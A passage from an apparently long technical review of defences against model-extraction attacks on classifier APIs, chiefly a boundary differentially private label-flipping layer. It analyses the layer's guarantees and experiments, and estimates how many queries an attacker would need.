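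Many attackers don't need μ. Miller and colleagues object that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed that the stolen weights differ from the mean, but not that the attacker fails to get a good classifier. The defence keeps its answers accurate, so the attacker's labels are mostly accurate too. When attackers used their replicas to craft inputs that evade the target, randomisation reduced their success rate only from 80% to 65% on some data sets. In the example of the two heights, an attacker who sends data for realistic people learns nothing about how the model treats impossible ones. The replica's weights may be far off, but it still agrees with the target on the inputs that customers send.

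Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove a more general version of this. Their defender picks classifier i with probability pᵢ at each query. An attacker who draws inputs from the same distribution as the users can copy the scheme to within an error of

minᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼΔᵢⱼ,

where Δᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which classifiers i and j disagree. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so this error is at most twice the error rate of the worst classifier. Suppose the defender tosses a fair coin between two classifiers, each wrong on 5% of inputs. They disagree on at most 10% of inputs, and an attacker who copies either one will differ from the defender's answers at most 5% of the time. The defender's own answers would differ just as often if a customer sent every query twice.

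This result doesn't depend on flat boundaries or on the shape of the noise, so it supports the "no free lunch" claim better than the averaging attack does. To keep the attacker's error high, the defender has to use classifiers that disagree a lot, and some of these must be inaccurate. Vorobeychik and Li saw this in tests on the Enron emails, where they trained two spam filters on separate halves of the features and chose between them at random. This made the attacker's copy less accurate, but the benefit faded as the filters' training data grew, probably because the filters became more alike.

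They also work out when the trade is worth making. Let β be the weight the defender gives to the attacker's error and 1 − β the weight given to the defender's own. If two classifiers have error rates ε₁ > ε₂, the defender should choose between them with a fair coin toss when βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂), and otherwise use only the better one. For error rates of 8% and 5%, a disagreement Δ of 10% and equal weights, the defender should toss the coin, which lowers the defender's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and leaves the attacker with an error of 5%.

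The theorem guarantees only that the number of queries stays manageable in theory (polynomial in the precision sought), so a defence could still make copying slow or conspicuous. Ten million random inputs are conspicuous. *Adversarial Learning*, a 2017 review, argues that randomly drawn queries look nothing like legitimate examples of any class, so a service could detect an attack from a few dozen of them. Active attacks have the same weakness. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that a statistical test could distinguish the inputs generated by their two active algorithms from the training data on all three data sets they checked. They hesitate to recommend blocking such inputs because some honest customers may also send unusual ones.

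An attacker who queries with realistic inputs would be harder to detect and would avoid the directions in which the defender can add the most noise. Simple averaging would no longer work, because real data lack the symmetry that makes the sideways components cancel. The attacker could instead fit an ordinary logistic regression to the labels, but the number of realistic inputs they can collect would then limit the number of queries.

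## A layer that flips labels near the boundary

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had to train a distribution of linear classifiers to randomise a classifier's weights. Zheng and colleagues wanted a defence that an owner could add to any trained model. Their boundary differentially private layer (BDPL) sits between the model and the customer and flips labels in the boundary zone. The 2019 version handles two classes. The longer 2022 version adds one form for several classes and another in which the zone has no sharp edge.

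Zheng and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defence's settings and the type of model, but not where the boundary lies.

### From query to answer

The owner picks the zone's half-width Δ and a privacy parameter ε, which fixes the flip probability ρ. (This ε has nothing to do with the error that the same letter often denotes.) For an input with d features, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, the layer takes these steps:

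1. If it has a stored answer for exactly this input, it returns that answer.
2. Otherwise it runs the model and notes the label.
3. It makes shifted copies of the input, two for each feature, one with that feature raised by Δ and one with it lowered by Δ. It runs the model on these 2d copies in turn.
4. If a copy gets a different label, the layer stops checking. It flips the original label with probability ρ, stores the result and returns it.
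5. If no copy gets a different label, it returns the model's own label and stores nothing.

Suppose a model with two features labels an input positive when x₁ + x₂ > 0, and Δ is 0.125. For the input (0.05, 0.04), the sum is 0.09. Lowering either feature by Δ makes the sum negative and changes the label, so the layer adds noise. For (0.08, 0.08), the sum is 0.16. Lowering either feature by Δ leaves the sum positive, so the customer gets the true label.

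### Deriving the flip probability

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about people. It limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any published result, and ε sets the limit. Zheng and colleagues apply the idea to pairs of labels. Let y₁ and y₂ be the model's labels for two inputs in the zone, and A(y₁) and A(y₂) the noisy answers. The layer satisfies ε-boundary differential privacy if, for every such pair,

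e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε.

The ratio in the middle is the odds that the two true labels agree, given the two noisy answers. At ε = 0.01 it has to lie between 0.990 and 1.010, so an attacker who has seen both answers can be at most 50.25% sure that the labels agree, or that they differ.

The noise itself is randomised response, a technique that survey researchers developed for sensitive questions. Respondents randomise their yes or no, so nobody can hold a particular answer against them. Let p be the probability that the layer keeps the true label, and suppose the two noisy answers agree. The true labels also agree if the layer kept both or flipped both, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². They differ if it flipped exactly one, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the odds to the largest permitted value gives

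(p² + (1 − p)²) / (2p(1 − p)) = e^ε.

To solve this, write p = 1/2 + b, where b is the bias towards the truth. The numerator becomes 1/2 + 2b² and the denominator 1/2 − 2b², so

4b² = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

Taking the square root and rearranging gives the paper's formula:

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε).

If the noisy answers differ, the same odds become their reciprocal, which gives the lower limit. The equation has a second solution with p below one half, but a layer that used it would return the wrong label more often than the right one.

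At ε = 0.01, the setting in most of the experiments, b is 0.035 and the flip probability is 0.465. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) copies the formula correctly but gives the flip probability at ε = 0.01 as 0.48, which would need an ε of about 0.003. The number of repeats an attacker needs depends on the square of b, so a flip probability of 0.48 instead of 0.465 would roughly triple that number.

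| ε | Flip probability ρ | Odds that a single answer is true | Repeats for 99% confidence in one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.465 | 1.15 | 1,840 |
| 0.08 | 0.400 | 1.50 | 230 |
| 0.16 | 0.359 | 1.79 | 115 |
| 0.64 | 0.222 | 3.51 | 30 |

The last two columns are new calculations, not results from the papers. The repeat counts come from the majority-vote formula, on the assumption that each repeat gets fresh noise. A normal approximation gives a value closer to 1,080 for the first figure.

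The third column shows that this ε is not comparable with the one in ordinary randomised response, where a single answer has odds of e^ε. Odds of 1.15 correspond to an ordinary ε of about 0.14, which is 14 times the nominal value. The values differ because the definition limits how much a pair of answers reveals about whether two labels agree. That evidence depends on the product of two small biases, so it is far weaker than the evidence either answer gives about its own label.

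### What the guarantee leaves out

*Towards Privacy Protection In the Era of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zheng, 2021) includes the full proof, which treats p² + (1 − p)² and 2p(1 − p) as the attacker's posterior probabilities. This is correct only if the attacker considers all four combinations of true labels equally likely beforehand, an assumption missing from the proof.

Real attackers know more than that. Two inputs a billionth apart almost certainly have the same label, so an attacker might put the odds of agreement at 999 to 1 before querying the API. No defence can bring those odds below 1.01, so even an API that returned nothing would violate the definition as written.

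A natural repair is to limit how much the two answers can change the odds that the two labels agree. If all four combinations of labels are equally likely, this gives the same flip probability. But the repaired limit fails once the attacker knows one of the labels, for example because that input is a case with a documented outcome that the model is known to predict correctly. The answer for the other input is then direct evidence about that input's label. At ε = 0.01, it changes the odds of agreement by a factor of 1.15, while the guarantee's limit is 1.01.

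An attacker can learn more by combining many answers. Both versions of the paper claim that the attacker cannot find the boundary within the zone, no matter how many queries they send. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* repeats the claim and says ε controls how precisely an attacker can learn the boundary. But the proof covers only two answers at a time. Ordinary differential privacy has rules for adding up what successive answers reveal, and the total grows with the number of answers. Zheng and colleagues prove no such rule for their definition, and the table shows what an attacker can do with 1,840 answers. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) built an attack that averages repeated answers, which requires fresh noise in each answer. The layer's cache blocks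 exact repeats, but the attacker can still query neighbouring inputs.

An attacker who has narrowed the model down to a few candidates doesn't need neighbours. Xian and colleagues consider a defence that chooses the label of every input in some region by a fair coin toss, and a second model that disagrees with the target throughout that region and nowhere else. Both models fit the noisy answers equally well, so an attacker who looks for the best fit can't choose between them. Xian and colleagues present the layer as an example of this defence, but its flip probability is 0.465, so the target matches 53.5% of the answers from the zone and its rival only 46.5%. Every answer from the zone helps to distinguish the two models, so an attacker can identify the target with 99% confidence by querying about 1,840 different inputs there.

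The argument has a second gap when the target is a linear classifier. The rival would have to reverse the labels on both sides of the boundary inside the zone and leave them alone outside. Along a line crossing the zone, its labels would run negative, positive, negative, positive. No linear classifier can produce that pattern, so an attacker who knows that the target is linear can rule out the rival even if the noise is a fair coin toss.

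In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a different defence with the same limitation. They classify many slightly noisy copies of each input and return the most common label, so neighbouring inputs tend to get the same answer. They prove an upper bound on how much one released answer helps an observer tell an input from its neighbours. But they exclude model extraction from their claims because masking single answers "does not directly counter aggregate function-level extraction".

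The guarantee also doesn't cover the zone's edges, because answers outside the zone are exact. At ε = 0.01, the all-negative test for the edges needs 13 draws per step, compared with 15 for ρ = 0.4. In one dimension, an attacker can find both edges to within 0.001 with 260 queries and take their midpoint to estimate the boundary, while learning the label of a single input inside the zone takes 1,840 queries.

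For a flat boundary in 113 features, the number in one of the paper's data sets, the same calculation gives 114 edge searches. These take about 21,700 queries in total, with a 99% chance that every search succeeds. Using the belief search to find the boundary from answers inside the zone would take about 740,000 queries. Both totals are again new calculations, and they assume that the attacker can draw separate noise from neighbouring inputs and that both ends of every search lie outside the zone.

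### Which inputs the check catches

For most models, no formula gives the distance from an input to the boundary, so Zheng and colleagues use the shifted copies instead. They call these copies corner points because they are the corners of a diamond around the input. The diamond contains all points within Δ of the input in L1 distance, which adds up the changes in all the features.

If a corner has a different label from the input, the boundary crosses the line between them. That line has length Δ, so the boundary is less than Δ away. This half of the proof holds for a boundary of any shape, and it means that the check never flags an input outside the zone. The paper says that the check works "without false negatives", but the argument rules out only false positives, so the check may still miss inputs inside the zone.

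For a flat boundary and L1 distance it overlooks none. Changing one feature by Δ changes the score w·x + β by Δ|wᵢ|, so some corner changes label whenever

|w·x + β| < Δ · max|wᵢ|.

Dividing the score by the largest weight gives the exact L1 distance to the plane, because the smallest total change that reaches the plane alters only the feature with that weight.

Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind, divides the score by the length of the whole weight vector. In Euclidean terms, the check therefore catches inputs up to a distance of

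Δ · max|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²).

This equals Δ when only one feature matters and shrinks to Δ/√d when all weights are the same size. The input (0.08, 0.08) in the earlier example is 0.113 from the boundary in a straight line, which is less than 1/8, yet the check passes it. With 113 equally weighted features, a Δ of 0.125 protects only inputs within 0.012 of the boundary. An owner who thinks of Δ as a Euclidean distance could get a zone less than a tenth as wide as intended.

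Even in L1 distance, checking the corners can miss a nearby curved boundary. Suppose the input is at (0, 0), Δ = 0.125, and the other class occupies a disc of radius 0.05 around (0.06, 0.06). The disc comes within 0.05 of the input in L1 distance, but none of the four corners lies inside it. Zheng and colleagues assume that Δ is small enough that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

The check behaves oddly with categories. The experiments encode each category as its own feature, which is 1 if the category applies and −1 if it doesn't. A shift of 1/8 can turn a 1 into 0.875, producing an input that no customer would send, such as a mushroom that is 94% brown. A logistic regression responds to such a shift, but a decision tree that splits halfway between −1 and 1 treats 0.875 the same as 1. Zheng and colleagues list decision trees among the models that the layer supports. On purely categorical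 data, the layer would never change such a tree's answer for a real record, so it would neither affect customers nor hinder an attacker who sends realistic records.

Zheng and colleagues concede that the check may be unreliable for images with thousands of features. The shifted copies may not resemble real images, and the model's labels for them may reveal little about the boundary that matters. They suggest running the check on a compressed representation inside the model, or estimating distance from the model's gradients. Either change would require access to the model's internals, so the layer would no longer work with every model.

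### The price of checking

An input outside the zone needs all 2d extra model runs before the layer can return its label unchanged. Zheng reports that one run takes 70 to 90 microseconds for logistic regression, 400 to 500 for a small neural network and 600 to 700 for a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. With 113 features, the 226 extra runs add about 18 milliseconds to a logistic regression's answer and a tenth of a second to the small network's. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so the 6,144 extra runs of the convolutional network would take about four seconds. These totals assume the model classifies the copies one at a time, and batches would be faster.

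Zheng and colleagues expect the average to be much lower because the check stops at the first changed label. But stopping early saves time only for inputs in the zone, and they assume that most users' queries lie outside it.

Their shortcut, called N-shot sampling, is to examine only N sampled features. This greatly reduces computation, but the layer may miss an input whose label can be changed only by features outside the sample. With 113 features and a random sample of ten, it misses 91% of the inputs for which only one feature can change the label, and 13% of those for which 20 features can. For a flat boundary, almost any feature can change the label of an input next to the boundary, so most misses occur near the edge of the zone, where only the features with the largest weights can change it.

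Response times may also reveal the zone, a risk that Zheng and colleagues don't discuss. The two-class layer stores answers only for inputs in the zone. If an attacker sends the same input twice, the second reply comes from the cache when the input is in the zone, and after another 2d model runs when it isn't. If the attacker can measure the difference over the network, two queries replace the 13 draws per step, and about 40 queries are enough to find both edges of a one-dimensional zone to within 0.001. Storing every answer would close this leak, but first replies would still arrive sooner for inputs that trigger an early stop. The owner could prevent that by always running the full check or by delaying replies so that they all take the same time.

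### Several classes

A model with more than two classes has a boundary between each pair of neighbouring classes. The longer version of the paper reduces this to the two-class case by choosing one rival class for each input in the zone. The rival is the most common label among the examined corner points that changed label. The layer then returns either the true class or the rival, with the same probabilities as before. For a handwritten 3 that could almost pass for an 8, it returns 3 about 53.5% of the time and 8 otherwise.

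The vote is meant to find the class across the nearest boundary, but it can pick a different one. A nearby class that only one feature can reach gets fewer votes than a more distant class that many features can reach. Where three classes meet, the layer hides only one of the two nearby boundaries.

Flipping labels to a single rival class hides the true label better than spreading the flips over all the classes. Zheng and colleagues suggest spreading them because they worry that the noise may concentrate on particular pairs of classes. But as the earlier ten-class example showed, flips spread over nine wrong classes leave the true class well ahead. To hide it, the layer would have to return all ten classes about equally often, and so give a wrong answer nine times out of ten. Using a single rival does show the attacker which two classes meet nearby. If the layer labels neighbouring images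 as a mixture of 3s and 8s, the images lie between those two classes.

### A zone without an edge

The owner of a sharply bounded zone has to choose Δ well, since the layer does nothing beyond it. The longer paper therefore offers a soft-margin version that adds some noise to every answer and most to those near the boundary. It keeps the formula for the flip probability but replaces ε with

ψ = ε · u/Δ,

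where u is the input's distance from the boundary. At the boundary ψ is zero, and the answer is a fair coin toss. At distance Δ the noise equals that of the original version, and further out it fades without ever reaching zero. Any two inputs within Δ of the boundary still satisfy the pairwise guarantee at level ε. This version stores every answer.

To measure u, the layer guesses a distance and shifts each feature by that amount. It halves the guess if a label changes and doubles it if none does. If followed literally, this rule ends up alternating between two guesses, one twice the other, so the layer is presumably meant to narrow the gap between them. Each guess can take 2d model runs, where d is the number of features, so ten guesses with 113 features can take up to 2,260 runs.

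For small ψ, the formula for the bias simplifies. The right-hand side of 4b² = (e^ψ − 1)/(e^ψ + 1) is then close to ψ/2, which gives

b ≈ √(ψ/8) = √(εu/(8Δ)).

The bias grows with the square root of distance. Putting it into the majority-vote formula gives the number of repeats needed to learn the label of an input at distance u:

r ≈ 4Δ ln(1/δ) / (εu).

Halving the distance to the boundary doubles the number of repeats needed. In Castro and Nowak's terms, the exponent κ is 3/2, so the number of queries needed to locate the boundary grows as one over the error for an active attacker and as one over the error squared for a passive one. Each extra decimal place therefore takes the active attacker ten times as many queries. The active attacker needs more queries than under constant noise but fewer than under the straight-line curve. Knowing the soft margin's exact noise curve doesn't improve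 the rate, because that curve is steepest at the boundary.

With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.16, the setting in the main soft-margin experiment, the formulas give these values:

| Distance from the boundary | Flip probability | Repeats for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.496 | 144,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.487 | 14,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.460 | 1,440 |
| 0.125 | 0.359 | 115 |
| 1 | 0.124 | 16 |

These rates and counts are new calculations from the published formula. They show that the soft margin removes the main weakness of the original layer, because the attacker can no longer look for an edge and must extract the boundary from increasingly noisy answers. However, users get wrong answers even far from the boundary. At a distance of 1 (the bottom row), which is half the range of a feature, answers are still wrong one time in eight. With ε at 0.01, as in the original version, they would be wrong two times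 in five.

Scaling ε by (u/Δ)² instead of u/Δ would improve this trade-off. Under the current formula, the bias near the boundary grows with the square root of distance, because ε limits the evidence from a pair of answers and that evidence depends on the square of the bias. With the change, the bias would grow in proportion to distance, as in the straight-line case. An input at a distance of 0.001 would then take about 1.8 million repeats instead of 14,400, and the flip probability at a distance of 1 would drop from 12% to almost zero. Users would get more noise only within Δ of the boundary. Zheng and colleagues don't consider this variant, and nobody appears to have tested it.

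The paper's guarantee for the soft margin across the whole input space is weak. It limits ψ to 2ε/Δ, which is 2.56 at these settings and allows odds of 13 to 1. Zheng's proof swaps Δ/2 and 2/Δ partway through, and the stated limit holds only if every input is within an L1 distance of 2 from the boundary. This condition can fail with as few as three features. If the boundary is the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0, the input (1, 1, 1) is at a distance of 3. The error matters little in practice, since answers that far from the boundary are almost always true.

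## What the layer cost attackers and users in tests

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on models trained on three public data sets. Mushrooms describes 8,124 mushrooms, and its models predict which are poisonous. Adult contains 48,842 census records. Some of its models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and others predict the person's race. GSS is a social survey with 16,127 records, and its models predict how happy the respondents are. Each data set has 101 to 113 features. For each of the four tasks, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, making eight target models in all.

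The tests used line-search code written by Tramèr and colleagues to attack these models. Each search stops once two differently labelled inputs are within 0.05 of each other. The attacker then trains a replica of the same type as the target on up to 20,000 collected answers. The attack as described does not account for false answers.

### Extraction rates inside the zone

With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01 (a flip probability of 0.465), the layer lowered the extraction rate by up to 12 points once the attacker had sent about 5,000 queries. For the neural networks that predict race and happiness, the drop was only 5 or 6 points.

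These rates cover only inputs in the boundary zone, so the effect on the whole replica is smaller. If 20% of all inputs lie in the zone and the extraction rate elsewhere is unchanged, a 12-point drop in the zone lowers the overall rate by 2.4 points.

Xian and colleagues plot the published results for Mushrooms and Adult, which show an extraction rate near 80% in the zone at 20,000 queries. The API's answers there match the model's true labels only 53.5% of the time. The replicas are much more accurate than the answers they learned from because fitting a boundary averages out the noise in thousands of labels. For a flat boundary and evenly spread inputs, a replica reaches 80% agreement in the zone if its boundary runs parallel to the target's at a distance of 0.4Δ, or 0.05. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that an attacker cannot find the boundary within the zone.

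To check whether concentrating the noise in the zone helps, Zheng and colleagues also compared the layer with uniform flips on the logistic regression for Mushrooms, using up to 6,000 queries. They added uniform flips one at a time until both defences gave almost the same extraction rate over all inputs. On inputs in the zone, the rate was then 5 to 7 percentage points lower with the layer. They report that the replica made 30% to 50% more errors there, which implies an error rate of roughly 15% with uniform flips and 21% with the layer.

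Both replicas agreed with the target about equally often overall, so the one trained against the layer must have been the better copy outside the zone. The test therefore shows that the layer moves the attacker's errors towards the boundary. It doesn't show which defence changes fewer answers for users, because neither version of the paper reports how many the uniform flips changed.

*Model Privacy* (2025), a later framework for judging such defences, recommends comparing them only at the same utility loss, meaning the same average difference between altered and unaltered answers. If 20% of users' queries fall in the zone, the layer changes 9.3% of all answers, so the fair comparison is with flipping every answer with probability 0.093. Under uniform flipping, the belief search finds a one-dimensional threshold to within 0.001 in about 36 queries. Finding both edges of the layer's zone to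 the same precision takes 260. By this new calculation, concentrating the noise makes a simple search take about seven times as many queries for the same utility loss, although 260 is still a small number.

### Zone width, ε and the soft margin

The zone's width, Δ, affected the extraction rate more than ε did. Widening Δ from 1/64 to 1/8 lowered the rate by up to 12 points for logistic regression and 10 for the neural networks, though for the networks, going from 1/64 to 1/32 made little difference. Reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered the rate by at most 4 points. That reduction only raises the flip probability from 0.22 to 0.465 and does not change which inputs get noise.

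The soft margin adds some noise to every answer. Zheng and colleagues set its ε to 0.16 so that utility again exceeded 80%. This version protected the Mushrooms and GSS models better than the original layer did, especially in the first 5,000 queries. For logistic regression, the extraction rate fell by another 4 points.

The researchers then varied the settings on the two GSS models. Reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered the extraction rate by up to 25 points for logistic regression and 15 for the neural network. But changing ε also changed utility by 35 points, so the strongest protection left users with a very poor service. Changing Δ from 1/64 to 1/8 changed utility by only 10 points. The researchers conclude that ε gives the owner more control than Δ.

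The formula doesn't support the conclusion that ε has a larger effect than Δ. The noise at distance u depends on εu/Δ, so doubling ε has exactly the same effect as halving Δ. The experiments varied ε by a factor of 64 and Δ by a factor of 8, which is enough to explain why ε appeared to have the larger effect.

### A test on image classifiers

The longer version of the paper adds a test against ActiveThief, an attack that Pal and colleagues published in 2020. The targets were convolutional networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photos of objects). The attacker had no images from either set and used photos from ImageNet, a large public collection, resized to fit.

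One version of the attack picks photos at random. A stronger version prioritizes photos near the decision boundary and a varied selection. With Δ = 1/7 and ε = 0.01, the layer lowered the random version's extraction rate by 1.5 points on both targets, and the stronger version's by 4 points on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10. The reduction is larger for the attack that looks for the boundary, as the defenders' premise implies, but both reductions are small.

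The researchers measured both extraction and utility on test images, so the attacker's losses can be compared with the users'. Utility settled above 90%. Even a 5-point loss for users would exceed the attacker's loss in all four tests. Widening the zone to Δ = 1/4 hindered the attacker on MNIST noticeably more than narrower zones did, and utility stayed above 80%.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that the unreliable corner check on images kept the layer from performing at its best.

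### Does the extraction rate have a ceiling?

In most of the line-search tests, the extraction rate levelled off before 5,000 queries, though the slowest cases took 15,000 or 20,000. Zheng and colleagues infer that the layer imposes a "theoretical upper bound" on extraction, however many queries the attacker sends. Yan and colleagues, who later attacked the layer by flooding it with queries, point out that the rate in these experiments could still approach 90%.

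There is a theorem that counts against a permanent ceiling. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, consider a learner who gets labels with errors and picks the model that disagrees with them least often. The flip probability η(x) may vary from input to input but must stay below one half. Let S be the set of inputs on which some candidate model disagrees with the true labels. On average, that candidate disagrees with the noisy labels more often than the correct model does, and the difference is

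∫_S (1 − 2η(x)) dp(x),

where p is the distribution of inputs. This is positive whenever S contains a positive share of the inputs. With enough data, the learner therefore finds a model that matches the true labels, provided the class of models it searches contains one. Zheng and colleagues' attacker meets that condition by using the same type of model as the target. Xian and colleagues rely on this theorem in an appendix to conclude that an attacker can extract the model exactly if the flip probability stays below one half by a fixed amount.

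At a flip probability of 0.465, the factor 1 − 2η is 0.07. A candidate that is wrong on 10% of the attacker's queries, all in the zone, therefore disagrees with the noisy answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than the target does. To tell the two models apart with 99% confidence, the attacker needs up to 1,840 answers on inputs where they differ, or up to 18,400 queries in total. If the candidate is wrong on only 1% of queries, the total rises to as much as 184,000. Choosing among many candidates takes even more queries. An extraction rate that improves this slowly will look flat on a graph that ends at 20,000 queries.

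Finding the model with the fewest disagreements, as the theorem requires, is computationally hard, so most training methods minimise a smoother measure of error instead. Manwani and Sastry show that these substitutes generally don't tolerate noise that varies from input to input. Squared error, for example, gives the right linear classifier under uniform flips, but uneven flips can tilt it. The logistic regressions in the tests used cross-entropy, another smooth measure, so some of their replicas may really have learned a wrong boundary.

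Such a ceiling would come from the attacker's training method, which the attacker can change. For example, the attacker could fit a model flexible enough to represent the noisy probabilities. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones. With two classes, the right label always has a probability above one half, so a model that matched those probabilities would rank the right label first. An attacker could also search for the zone's edges. The estimate for that attack was 21,700 queries for a flat boundary in 113 features, just beyond the range the researchers tested.

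### What users lose

Zheng and colleagues argue that the defence harms the attacker more than it harms users. In one of their tests with no defence in place, an attacker needed 15,000 queries to raise the extraction rate from 90% to 97%. Adding the layer cancelled this gain but reduced utility by 11%. They count the attacker's loss as 15,000 queries and the users' loss as roughly 11% of that, or about 1,500.

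This assumes that users send exactly as many queries as the attacker. At Amazon's old price, the attacker's 15,000 queries cost $1.50, which the attacker pays only once. If customers send 15,000 queries every day, the layer gives them about 1,650 altered answers a day. Each wasted query costs the attacker a small fixed sum, while the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the customer does with it.

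A better estimate of the users' cost starts from the share z of their queries that fall in the zone. With a flip probability of ρ, the agreement that users lose is

1 − U = ρz.

Dividing the lost agreement by ρ gives the share of queries in the zone. At ρ = 0.465, a utility of 90% means that about 22% of test records were in the zone, and a utility of 80% means that about 43% were. With Δ = 1/8, about half of the eight models had a utility near 90%, and all but one of the others were above 80%. The exception was the logistic regression that predicts income. Its utility was below 80%, so more than 43% of its test records must have been in the zone. The premise that most users' queries lie far from the boundary therefore barely holds for this model, if at all.

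The direct cause of the exception is that more records lie close to this model's boundary. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the model's small number of parameters and features, which they say forces the layer to alter more answers. But the flip probability is the same for every model, and the neural network that predicts income from the same features kept its utility above 80%.

In the results that Xian and colleagues plot, utility falls from around 90% at 1,000 queries to around 80% at 20,000. This is a little puzzling, because if users' queries come from a fixed test set, the expected utility is 1 − ρz at any number of queries. Neither version of the paper explains the decline.

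Users who care about the truth lose less than the lost agreement suggests, because some flips correct a mistake. Let q be the model's accuracy on inputs in the zone. With two classes, a noisy answer is right if the model was right and the layer kept its label, or if the model was wrong and the layer flipped it. The accuracy in the zone is then

q(1 − ρ) + (1 − q)ρ = q − ρ(2q − 1),

and the accuracy lost over all queries is

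ρz(2q − 1).

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 430 of them fall in the zone, and the model is right about 70% of these borderline cases. The layer flips 200 of the 430 answers. On average, 140 of these flips turn a right answer into a wrong one, and 60 turn a wrong answer into a right one. The number of correct decisions falls by 80, so the service loses 20 points of agreement but 8 points of accuracy.

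For the same zone and flip probability, the loss depends on q as follows:

| Model's accuracy in the zone | Accuracy in the zone with the layer | Accuracy lost over all queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 points |
| 70% | 51.4% | 8 points |
| 90% | 52.8% | 16 points |
| 100% | 53.5% | 20 points |

The layer reduces accuracy more when the model is better at borderline cases. If a model classified every mushroom correctly, each flip would introduce an error, and some flips would label a poisonous mushroom edible. With more than two classes, a flip helps only when the rival class the layer picked is the true one. The loss in accuracy is then ρz(q − r), where r is the share of inputs in the zone for which this happens. Since r can't exceed 1 − q, the loss is at least as large as with two classes.

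An average over all users also doesn't show how unevenly the loss is spread. In the loan example, utility is 80%, but the whole loss falls on the 430 applicants inside the zone, who get the model's original answer only 51.4% of the time. The 570 applicants outside it lose nothing.

Caching makes each of these errors permanent. A customer who doubts an answer and asks again gets the same one. An honest customer also has no reason to query neighbouring records the way an attacker would.

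### A framework for the trade-off

Xian and colleagues propose comparing the effects on both sides with a graph that has the "server's utility" on the horizontal axis and the "adversary's utility" on the vertical. When the API returns labels, these are the utility U and the extraction rate R. Each pairing of an attack and a defence gives one point, and they call a set of such points an adversary-benignity curve.

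On a plot of the attacker's utility against the server's, the defender wants points below the 45-degree line, where users keep more of the model's answers than the attacker reproduces. In an example with a flat boundary in three dimensions, the defence distorts the model's scores with a sine wave. One choice of distortion and queries favours the attacker, with a utility of 86% for the server and 92% for the attacker, while another favours the defender, with 98% for the server and 90% for the attacker.

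Their main theorem describes a case that falls exactly on the line. The defence, as already discussed, answers with a fair coin toss throughout some region, and a rival model differs from the target only in that region. The attacker draws queries at random from the same distribution used to measure both utilities, and picks whichever model best fits the answers.

If the region contains a share s of that distribution, users lose half of the answers in it, so the server's utility is 1 − s/2. The attacker has to guess between the target and the rival. A right guess gives a perfect replica, and a wrong one gives a replica that disagrees with the target on a share s of inputs, so the attacker's average utility is also 1 − s/2. If the region contains 40% of inputs, both utilities are 80%.

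Xian and colleagues say that the layer's results on the Mushrooms and Adult datasets match the theorem well. At 1,000 queries, the server's utility is about 90% and the adversary's about 62%. As queries increase to 20,000, both move towards 80%.

The match is probably a coincidence. Two of the theorem's conditions fail, because the layer's coin is slightly biased and a linear model has no such rival. The theorem also requires both utilities to be measured on the same distribution, but Zheng and colleagues measured utility on test records and extraction on inputs in the zone. If both were measured in the zone, the server's utility would be 53.5% and the adversary's still about 80%, which is far above the line on the attacker's side, whereas the theorem would put both at 50%.

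The paper also treats the contest as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the queries, the defender responds by picking a defence from a fixed list, and the attacker trains a replica on the answers. To make the problem solvable, Xian and colleagues let the API return scores instead of labels. In a test with two features and 48 sine-wave defences, the optimised queries gradually moved out of the areas with flipped labels, and some settled on the defended model's boundary. In tests on images of digits and clothing, nearly all the results fit what the researchers expected from queries optimised for the attacker. None of these tests included the layer, but an attacker who optimised queries against it might move them to the edge of the zone, where the answers become reliable.

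## Flooding the layer with queries, and the monitored noise proposed in reply

The attackers in these tests treated each answer as accurate. Another research group tried sending the same query many times and averaging the replies. Li and colleagues (2020) first described this query-flooding parameter duplication attack in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, and Yan and colleagues extended it later that year. Both papers also propose a defence that adapts the noise to the queries.

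### From averaged answers to parameters

To copy a linear or logistic regression with n features, the attacker chooses n + 1 inputs, sends each one r times and averages the r answers to each. The attacker then puts the averages into the same equations that Tramèr and colleagues solved for undefended models. The attacker must know the form of the model to write down the equations, but needs only black-box access and no knowledge of the parameters or the training data.

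The one-feature model from the start has scores of 0.018 at x = 0 and 0.881 at x = 1. If the defender adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score, a single answer at x = 0 is useless and may be negative. But if the attacker repeats each query 10,000 times and averages the answers, the noise in each average has a standard deviation of only 0.001. The attacker can then solve the two equations to find the boundary at 2/3 with a typical error of 0.003, using 20,000 queries in total.

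The boundary layer returns only labels. Averaging many labels for one input shows how often the layer returns each class. Outside the zone, the layer always returns the same label for a given input, and inside it, the layer returns the true class with the same probability everywhere. The average therefore reveals the true label and whether the input is in the zone, but not how far the input is from the boundary. An attacker can't solve for the parameters with n + 1 such averages and has to combine repeated queries with a search.

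The soft-margin version of the layer does reveal distances, because its flip probability depends on them. If b is the measured bias towards the more frequent label, inverting the published formula gives the distance

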